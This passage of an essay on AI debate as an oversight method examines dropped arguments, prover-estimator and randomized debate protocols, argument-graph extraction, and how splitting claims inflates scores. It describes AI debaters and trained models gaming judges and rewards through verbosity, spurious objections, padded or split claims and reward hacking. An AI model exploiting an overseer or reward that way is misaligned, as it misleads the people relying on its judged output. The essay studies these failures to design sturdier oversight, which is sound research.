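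Piotrowski then shortens the argument step by step to "Data centers → extinction!" Every reasonable judge, he says, will at some point refuse to count it as an argument. If that refusal is judge intervention, then all judges intervene, and they can disagree only about when they should. Real debates come close to his example. At the 2026 Tournament of Champions, he heard a team use the words "Increased artillery 17-fold" in arguing that Russia was ready to attack Europe.

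He also thinks the convention fails to keep the judge out of the debate. When a speaker presents only fragments of an argument, judges read parts of the evidence that the speaker skipped, or use their own knowledge of the topic to connect the fragments. Some wait for a later speech to supply the missing reason, then treat it as if the team had given it from the start. A debater who spends time explaining that an argument is incomplete may hear from the judge that she never really answered it.

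Piotrowski would count an argument only if it has a claim, a warrant and an impact (the reason it matters to the decision), and the judge can explain it back to the debaters without adding any reasoning. Nobody needs to answer an argument that fails this test. If a team completes it later, the judge should treat it as a new argument and ignore it if it comes too late.

A2 fails as Bob first states it, because he claims that the length can be false and gives the warrant that the sender supplies it, but does not say what would follow. Alice would therefore lose nothing by leaving it unanswered. If Bob explained in his closing speech how a false length could crash the program, a policy debate judge might welcome this as a proper extension, while Piotrowski would reject it as a new argument. Bob would have done better to enter A2 as a typed claim node, because the node's prose body explains how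 the crash could happen.

The test makes decisions less predictable, since judges draw the line in different places, as Piotrowski admits. A judge who dislikes an argument could also dismiss it as incomplete. But she only has to decide whether the reasoning is there, which she can do even for an argument she thinks is wrong. Making her write out the claim, warrant and impact in the debater's own words would leave little room for abuse. The test would not stop debaters from making too many arguments, though, because a trivial objection can be complete.

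More than twenty years ago, coaches were complaining that some Lincoln-Douglas debaters read out long lists of trivial objections, written by the debaters' own coaches, in the hope that an opponent would run out of time and drop one. Each objection takes a few seconds to make and usually longer to answer, so more false claims go unanswered and silence becomes less informative, its value falling from 0.90 towards 0.64. AI debaters may find the same tactic, given that the critics Kenton and colleagues trained were long-winded.

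The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA), the largest American school debate league, has no rule that silence concedes an argument. In 2011 Anderson quoted a guide from the league, then called the National Forensic League, that told judges to decide on the central questions "rather than on insignificant dropped arguments". Neither the current NSDA rules for policy, Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas debate nor the *Judge Instructions and Guidelines* for its tournaments mention dropped arguments. The custom of treating silence as concession survives anyway. One coach who commented on Anderson's post tells his students to hold up the official rules when an opponent says that "silence is concession" and ask where the phrase appears.

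### The judge as a blank slate

The convention is based on an ideal of the judge as a *tabula rasa*, or blank slate. *The Miracle Ballot* (2013), an article in the League's magazine, *Rostrum*, describes this as what coaches expect of every judge. In its modest form, the ideal means setting aside one's opinions about the topic. An older NSDA *Public Forum Debate Ballot* tells judges to decide the round "as it is debated", and the association's current *Judging Debate* page gives similar advice.

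The more ambitious version leaves even the standards of judgement to the debaters. If they disagree about whether a dropped argument counts as true, they have to argue about that too, and the judge follows whoever argues it better. Communication scholars argued about this approach in the 1980s. In 1984 Robert Rowland questioned what debate judged this way could contribute to the theory of argument, Walter Ulrich defended this "blank slate" approach by describing debate as a form of dialectic, and Rowland replied. Some objected that the approach led to relativism, because any argument would be sound if somebody judged it so. Others complained that judges who relied on the debaters for their standards could no longer act as critics.

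A defender could reply that a judge's standards can also be wrong, and that debaters can't contest standards they don't know in advance. This is a strong reason to announce the standards before the debate but a weak reason to have none, because two debaters could agree on a bad standard, or one could win the argument about standards by being better at that kind of argument.

Piotrowski accepts the modest form of the blank-slate standard and uses it to argue against treating unanswered arguments as conceded. He says a blank-slate judge may add neither her own opinions nor the reasons missing from a debater's argument. NCFCA takes a similar position in *Choosing a Winner* (2025), which lets judges apply "a filter of common sense" but asks them not to credit arguments that nobody made or dismiss an argument only because they disagree with it.

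AI debate needs a judge who sets aside her own views for most of the debate but assesses the last small claim for herself. If she accepted that claim because nobody had answered it, she would never check any part of the debate against the facts.

### Branches that nobody examined

Narrowing a debate down to one small claim leaves most of the argument unexamined. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that defends a large change to a program against an AI reviewer. The reviewer says one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a code library. They end up arguing about which version of the library the program uses, which a person can quickly check.

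The reviewer has said nothing about the hundreds of other functions, but has not conceded that they work. It had to pick one to challenge, and the debate followed that branch. If the judge finds that the library version is correct, she has learned that this objection fails. She can infer more only if the reviewer would have found any worse flaw that existed.

That inference fails for obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of her ten claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he challenges one range at random, he leaves each claim unchallenged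 90% of the time, whether it is true or false, so his silence about a claim is no evidence that it is true.

### A probability for every subclaim

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first proposed in 2025, prevents arguments from going unanswered. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, must assign a probability to every one. Alice then chooses which to pursue. In earlier protocols, Bob made that choice.

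The debate starts with Alice's answer and Bob's estimate of the probability that the answer to the question is yes. In each round:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
2. She divides the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each one.
4. The program works out what these probabilities imply about the current claim. Alice earns a reward if they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
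5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge assesses the remaining claim directly, and her answer takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose the patch is safe, but Bob puts the probability at 0.2. Alice says this is too low and offers two subclaims, both of which must be true for the patch to be safe: it stops every oversized input, and it breaks nothing else. If Bob gives each a probability of 0.9 and treats them as independent, the patch's probability should be 0.81, and Alice earns a reward proportional to the difference, 0.61. Bob can avoid the contradiction by giving each about 0.45. Alice then picks one and says 0.45 is too low. If the judge checks it and finds it true, Alice's reward is proportional to 0.55. Rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice can make up for what she lost earlier.

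Bob does not have to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In the prime number example, he can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot tell which one is false either, so whichever she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains very little from obfuscating.

This guarantee holds only if the limit on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, because he must consider every combination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a small, fixed number of subclaims in each round. They also prove that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure in their proof requires the true answers, so training would have to find him in some other way.

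The protocol also places a burden on honest provers by requiring their arguments to be stable. Otherwise, if a conclusion needs all 20 of its subclaims, Bob could give each a 95% chance, which implies only a 36% chance for the conclusion if he treats them as independent. Each estimate is off by just 0.05, so Alice would gain little by exposing any of them. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For a conclusion that needs all 20 subclaims, ρ is 20. For a majority vote among studies, two thirds of which support the conclusion, ρ is only 4.

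A correct claim loses if Alice can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake because an honest Bob can still, on average, defeat false claims when an argument is unstable. They corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error that affected the main theorem.

The protocol has a further drawback for a judge who wants reasons, because Bob supplies numbers but no objections. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the argument and counterargument of the original debate. It removes the problem of dropped arguments partly because Bob no longer makes arguments in prose.

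### Drawing one subclaim at random

The protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026 again lets Bob stay silent about nearly everything. As in the example from the published papers, Alice loses at once if her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her subclaims. Otherwise, Bob draws one of the subclaims at random to debate next. He weights the draw so that, if her conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which part is wrong.

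Over *d* rounds, he catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so Alice could survive a single debate with a false answer 63 times out of 64. By the formula for silence, one win by Alice would raise a judge's probability that her answer is true from 0.50 to 0.504. If she kept winning for about 190 debates, it would reach 0.95. That is still less work than checking everything, which would mean assessing almost a million claims if each step has 99 subclaims.

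| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Put a probability on every subclaim | Check the argument's sensitivity, then draw one subclaim |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Chance |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's | The same whatever Alice does |
| Main cost | Computation that grows steeply with the number of subclaims | Many repeated debates |

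The newer protocol seems better in most respects, although it still rejects correct claims that have only sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only the judge's answers, with no information about how she reaches them. Both results are theoretical, and it is unclear how well language models could follow either protocol.

Neither protocol treats an untouched subclaim as conceded. Repeated random draws give the judge a known degree of confidence in the conclusion, but a debater's choice to ignore a subclaim does not. An argument graph of such a debate should mark untouched subclaims as unexamined so that nobody mistakes them for points Bob accepted.

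### Drops that the extractor creates

An extracted graph can also make an answered argument look dropped. If no attack points at A2, a judge who relies on the graph cannot tell whether Alice ignored A2 or answered it and the extractor missed the link.

Even a fairly good extractor can make silence much less informative. In the invented example, opponents leave 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones unanswered. If the extractor misses half of all answers, false claims appear unanswered 55% of the time (the 10% that opponents ignored plus half of the 90% they answered), and true claims 95% of the time. Seeing no answer then raises the judge's probability that a claim is true from 0.50 to only 0.63, about the same as in the crowded debate, and a third of the claims that appear unanswered were in fact answered. If the extractor missed one answer in ten, the probability would be 0.83. The best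 model that Bhargava and colleagues tested on *Question Time* missed about three quarters of the links, though current models would probably do much better.

Human judges make the same mistake. The student who wrote to Anderson had tried answering several of an opponent's points together, and judges often voted on the individual points as if he had dropped them. Anderson calls these phantom drops, but warns that a general answer doesn't always cover every point. In his example, a debater says private military firms are necessary because of their speed, flexibility, staffing and resources. The reply that the country could bring back conscription answers only the point about staffing, so the other three are true drops. The reply that such firms are morally abhorrent, and that morality comes before practical needs, answers all four.

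An extractor therefore has to be able to link one answer to several arguments, or it will leave some of them looking unanswered.

The extractor can also make the opposite error. If it links an irrelevant remark by Alice to A2, the judge will think she has answered an argument that she dropped. The models that Sanayei and colleagues tested drew many false links, so this error may be just as common.

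Before counting an argument as dropped, the judge should have someone search the later speeches for an answer to it. This is much less work than extracting the whole graph again, because only a few missing answers are likely to matter to the verdict. Alice should also be allowed to point to the sentence where she answered A2, even after her last speech, as long as she adds nothing to it.

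## Who should control the structure

Letting Alice point to an answer that the extractor missed gives her a little control over the graph. Anyone with more control than that could change the verdict without making a single argument. Building and using a graph involves five powers: dividing the text into claims, labelling the claims, linking them, weighing them, and amending the record afterwards. The four formats assign these powers differently:

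| Power | Extraction after the debate | Judge's flow | Debaters label their claims | Live recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | Extractor | Judge, guided by the speakers' numbering | Debaters | Recorder |
| Label | Extractor | Judge, guided by signposts | Debaters | Recorder |
| Link | Extractor | Judge, guided by signposts | Debaters | Recorder |
| Weigh | Judge, or whoever sets the formula and base scores | Judge | Judge, though debaters may set starting strengths | Judge, though the recorder chooses what to keep |
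| Amend | Whoever may edit or rerun the extraction | Judge | Each debater, for its own claims | Recorder, sometimes at a debater's request |

Whoever divides the text can turn one of Alice's reasons into several, or merge two of Bob's objections into one. On a flow, the judge also decides what to leave out. The National Speech & Debate Association's training material tells judges not to try to write down every word, and to use the student's tone, inflection and signalling to find the most important points. A confident speaker may therefore get more of a weak case written down.

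Labels can hide a disagreement. In *ArgRE* (2026), AI agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software, and a model then labels each argument in the log as a proposal, a critique or a refinement. If the model labelled a critique as a refinement, an objection would look like a helpful suggestion. Debaters who choose their own labels can also pick ones that are hard to attack.

Whoever draws the links can aim an objection at the claim where it does the most damage, and whoever sets the weights can often get any verdict they want. A recorder that scores nothing can still influence the result by setting the agenda, as the localizer does in Gao and colleagues' system.

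A debater who can amend the structure can hide a lost argument. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, withdrawing a claim sets its strength to zero and weakens any claim that depends on it, but the formula for the overall thesis counts only the claims that remain. Suppose Alice has three independent claims with strengths of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the last because Bob has refuted it. Withdrawing the weak claim raises the strength of her thesis from 0.425 to 0.533. Withdrawing a bad argument is honest, but the judge should still be able to see that Alice made it and lost it. Khan and colleagues store the writer and time of every entry, and they assume that an attacker can add entries to the memory but cannot change existing ones. A debate could make that a rule for everyone, so that corrections are added as new entries and the originals are kept.

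### One reason entered three times

Suppose the length check is a single reason with a strength of 0.5, and nobody has attacked it yet. *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives a form of DF-QuAD that combines any number of supporters at once. This form subtracts each supporter's strength from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. The single reason therefore counts as 1 − (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

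Now suppose the graph has three nodes in its place: the patch reads the declared length, it compares that length with the space available, and it rejects any input that is too long. If each has a strength of 0.5, together they count as

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875.

If R has a base score of 0.5 and no other supporters, its strength rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although Alice has given no new reason to merge the patch. The rule also increases R's strength with each added node, even though the nodes are steps in one safeguard that fails if any step fails. If each of the three steps independently had a 50% chance of working, the whole check would work only one time in eight.

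Splitting also makes Bob's job harder. If A2 has a strength of 0.5 and attacks only one of the three nodes, the three together still count as 0.81. If Bob attaches A2 to all three, together they count as 0.58, which is more than the undivided reason counted as before he attacked it.

When debaters enter their own claims, Alice can split one argument into several claims herself, and Bob or the judge has to object. When the judge keeps a flow, she can number the steps as separate arguments, but the judge can write them in one row and Bob can answer them as a group. The judge isn't adding up strengths, so Alice benefits mainly because Bob has more arguments that he might fail to answer. With an extractor or recorder, Alice doesn't create the nodes, but she can still encourage a split by giving each step its own sentence. Bob can correct a live recorder at once, but he can correct an extractor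 only if the rules let him see its graph before the verdict.

Removing duplicates does not solve this problem. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines scores that measure the share of a text's claims that are true. A model could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and models trained to be repetitive or trivial easily scored over 80%. *CORE* therefore keeps only claims that do not follow from one another, but Alice's three steps would all remain because none implies the others. When the program valued all claims equally, it chose the finest division, keeping "excellent communication skills" and "excellent interpersonal skills" as separate claims. *CORE* therefore also weights claims by how informative they are, so it can keep a claim undivided if the whole is more informative than its parts are separately.

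Merging all similar arguments goes too far in the other direction. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues discuss an online debate about immortality in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*. One person argues that nobody has lived to 150, so we should not expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argues that everyone in history has died, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking. The reply that a possibility approaching zero is still not zero answers the second argument but does not clearly answer the first. If a program merged the two arguments, the reply would count against both.

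Amgoud and colleagues instead count only what each argument adds to the others. In a simple version, a second node of strength 0.5 that overlaps 80% with the first would count as 0.1, and the pair would have a combined strength of 0.55 instead of 0.75. In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David make this adjustment in a separate step before combining the strengths. Their work concerns attackers, but the same reasoning applies to supporters.

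Someone still has to measure the overlap. In *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments*, David, Delobelle and Mailly (2026) measure it by translating arguments into formal logic. They set the weights in their examples by hand, have not yet evaluated the translation, and describe the method's full potential for ordinary language as an open research direction. For now, a more practical approach would be for Bob to mark nodes that stand or fall together and for the judge to decide whether he is right. The judge could also check R's score after each speech. A jump from 0.75 to 0.94 after a speech with no new reason would be a clear warning of overlap.

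### When debaters cannot see the record

Bob can object to a split only if he knows what the judge is looking at. In competitive debate, teams often share their speeches as documents, and some judges now silently read the document instead of relying on what they hear. Truf, a debate coach, traces the habit to online debates with poor sound and says it continued after students returned to the classroom.

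When an opponent is hard to understand, a debater who answers only what she heard may drop an argument that the judge read, while one who answers the document may waste time on arguments that nobody spoke aloud. Some opponents exploit this by leaving crucial arguments out of the document, hoping the other side will miss them. Debaters now spend part of their cross-examination checking for hidden arguments, and some have stopped taking notes.

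Truf compares the situation to a private communication between one side and a judge, which courts prohibit. Truf proposes that judges disclose how they record a debate and what sources they use. They could still read the document, as long as everyone knows they do. This is one coach's account and does not establish how common the practice is, but the incentives it describes are plausible.

AI debaters share a complete transcript, so they don't mishear each other, but they could still be wrong about what the judge reads if they aren't told whether it is the prose, the graph or both. Alice might spend a paragraph qualifying S1 when the judge sees only a node without the qualification. Bob might leave a misleading node uncorrected because he assumes the judge will read the paragraph.

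Even with disclosure, the judge plays an active part in interpreting the debate. Jim Hanson, in *Adapting Is Cueing Judges' Reconstructions of Debates* (1999), argues that debaters lose control of an argument once they have made it. An opponent answers it, a partner defends it badly, or the judge connects it to another argument and gives it a meaning the speaker never intended. The judge then rebuilds the debate from these fragments. Hanson thinks even judges who try to be blank slates do this, since they build their decisions around dropped arguments and the decision rules debaters offer them.

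His evidence is that panels split and that judges take up to three hours to decide. This shows that judges do a lot of work after the speeches, but not that they reconstruct debates as freely as he suggests, since a careful judge might need three hours just to follow what the debaters said.

His practical example is more persuasive. A negative team that attacks the plan's effectiveness can present the attack directly against the affirmative's case, which encourages the judge to compare the two sides' evidence, or present it as a separate issue to avoid that comparison. Bob could likewise attach A2 to R instead of S1, which can change the winner under DF-QuAD. Hanson advises debaters to argue openly about how the judge should put the pieces together, and a graph at least gives them something specific to argue about.

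### Judge, debaters or extractor

One reason to let the judge control the structure is that she has to answer for the verdict. If she built the structure, she can explain each entry and cannot blame an extractor for a bad link. If Hanson is right that she will reconstruct the debate anyway, it is better for her to do it where others can inspect the result. But a judge who has already chosen a winner can arrange the structure to match, and a judge who doesn't understand the argument may divide it in the wrong places.

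Debaters know what they meant and understand the subject better than the judge. In theoretical work on recursive debate, including that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debaters already break a hard problem into simpler ones. Those protocols can allow this because their other rules, such as Li and colleagues' penalty for sensitive arguments, limit what a debater gains from a bad division. DF-QuAD, by contrast, rewards a debater for splitting a reason. Whether debaters can safely divide their own arguments therefore depends largely on how the judge or formula scores the pieces.

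A neutral extractor has no incentive to favour either side, but it can still do so by accident. If it is a copy of the debating model, it may miss the same gap in Alice's reasoning that she missed, or fill in a missing step because that step seems obvious to both.

Adding more extractors helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If *K* judges each have an error rate of ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their combined error is proportional to

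(1/*K*) ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ].

If three judges' scores are uncorrelated, their average has a third of the variance of a single judge's score. With a correlation of 0.5 it has two thirds, and with perfect correlation the extra judges don't reduce the variance at all. The best panel of three in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

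Carro and colleagues found a related problem when AI judges discussed a debate before voting. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the lone correct judge gave up its answer 18.7% of the time and the lone wrong judge corrected its answer 25.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had different assigned personas, so the difference may not come from the models alone. Neither study tested extractors, but both findings are good reasons to use a different model for extraction than for debating, and to run several extractors separately.

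No candidate should hold all five powers. Debaters know best what they meant and what they were answering, so they should propose the divisions and links, which their opponents can then challenge. An extractor built on a different model can look for missed answers and repeated points. The judge should settle disputes and weigh the arguments, because she must defend the result.

### Contesting the graph before the verdict

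After the last speech, both sides could receive a draft of the graph and object to it. Each objection would name a node or link, propose a change and cite the words in the transcript that justify it. For example, Bob could object that three supporting nodes describe the same length check. Alice could reply that two of them are separate safeguards, if her speech said so.

This uses the debaters' knowledge without letting either of them write the final graph. But it takes time, and a debater who is losing might object to everything. A limit on objections would help, as would a sensitivity check showing which links could change the verdict. The judge should also be able to correct entries that nobody contested. Otherwise, a version of the dropped-argument convention would apply to the graph, and Bob could lose because he overlooked a bad node.

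Outside reviewers can check the draft too. *Conch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to divide three competitive debates of 10,000 to 12,000 words into short arguments. Three experienced debaters reviewed the results and put the average precision at 93.2%. But precision does not measure how many arguments the model missed, and a missing objection may matter more than an extra node.

When the graph and the prose conflict, the prose should prevail, because the debaters wrote it and the graph is an interpretation or a shortened version of it. If Bob's one-line claim overstates the text below it, the judge should hold him to the text as he originally entered it, so that he can't add a convenient qualification after Alice attacks. Source links make the comparison quick. A judge could abuse this rule by saying that any inconvenient connection in the graph conflicts with the prose, then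 go back to deciding on general impression, so she should have to quote the passage that overrides the graph.

The debaters should also know the extraction rules in advance. Chen and colleagues treated any passage of fewer than 20 words as too short to contain a point of disagreement. Under that rule, if the extractor made Bob's 13-word sentence about the sender a separate passage, A2 would disappear from the analysis of where the two sides disagree. Unless Bob knew the rule, he would have no way to know that a longer sentence was safer.

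Publishing the rule would let Bob protect his objection, but it would also let Alice keep an awkward admission under 20 words. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this when the debaters are trained, because over thousands of debates a model can learn which kinds of writing win without reading the rules. Publishing the rule therefore gives a trained debater little extra help, and it makes it easier for opponents and auditors to recognise when someone is exploiting it. If a rule is easy to exploit, it is better to change it than to keep it secret.

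### What a weak judge can check

These procedures all rely on a judge who may know much less than the debaters. In an October 2026 comparison by Carro and colleagues, human judges were wrong in more than 40% of cases even after reading a short debate. Those debates were in prose and the judges never saw a graph, but the error rate is still a reason to place only modest trust in a single person's ruling on a disputed link.

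People's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Across debates judged alone and in groups, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up only 27.6% of the total. When group members voted separately and each vote was weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If a verdict depends on one disputed link, it would make sense to ask several people separately how they read it and how sure they are.

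AI judges varied more. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could help them little. Newer models may do better, but a designer should test the specific judge before giving it control of the graph.

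How the judge handles an objection also matters. Elasky and colleagues found that 94% of the errors one judge, gpt-oss, made after debates involved shortcuts, and none involved an attempt to verify the critic's claim. In 92% of cases, it gave the same verdict with a debate as with a single adviser. A larger Qwen judge took fewer shortcuts when it read debates, sometimes verified claims, and made fewer errors. Telling a judge like gpt-oss that Bob has contested a link might just give it another opinion to defer to.

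A weak judge should therefore get small questions. She can check whether a quotation appears in the transcript, whether two nodes come from the same sentence, and whether Alice ever mentioned the sender after Bob did. It is harder to tell whether three steps of a length check must all be right or all be wrong, because she would need some idea of how the check works. Bob would have to explain it, and she would have to judge his explanation. Carro and colleagues did not test tasks like these, so it is unknown how much easier they are than picking the right answer.

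### Debaters who learn to exploit the extractor

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a known extractor to see whether they learn to exploit it. In the nearest debate experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, a critic trained against a fixed judge became long-winded without being told that the judge favoured long answers. The researchers think that unless designers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to exploit the judge. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

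Outside debate, researchers have trained models on scores that depend on extracted claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods for making models more accurate. One of them, FactGRPO, extracts the claims from an answer and includes in its reward the term

*S* / (1 + *T*),

where *T* is the number of claims and *S* is the number that the evidence supports. An answer with one supported claim and no others earns 0.5. Dividing it into three supported claims earns 0.75. This is the split-reason problem again, in a reward that researchers have used to train a model.

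The reward also counts supported claims that are irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the model's biographies contained such claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. However, their first training run was a tenth as long as the original and its reward stayed flat. The rerun they used for their main comparison behaved similarly, so training may not have caused all of the irrelevant claims. The formula clearly rewards padding, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the model learned to pad.

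A debater trained to raise R's score would have the same incentive to split its reasons, and judging by Kenton and colleagues' critic, it might well learn to. One could limit the number of nodes per speech, as they limited critiques to 150 words. Their limit kept training stable but stopped critics from explaining some points clearly. A node limit would have a similar drawback, because an honest debater with four independent reasons might have room for only three.
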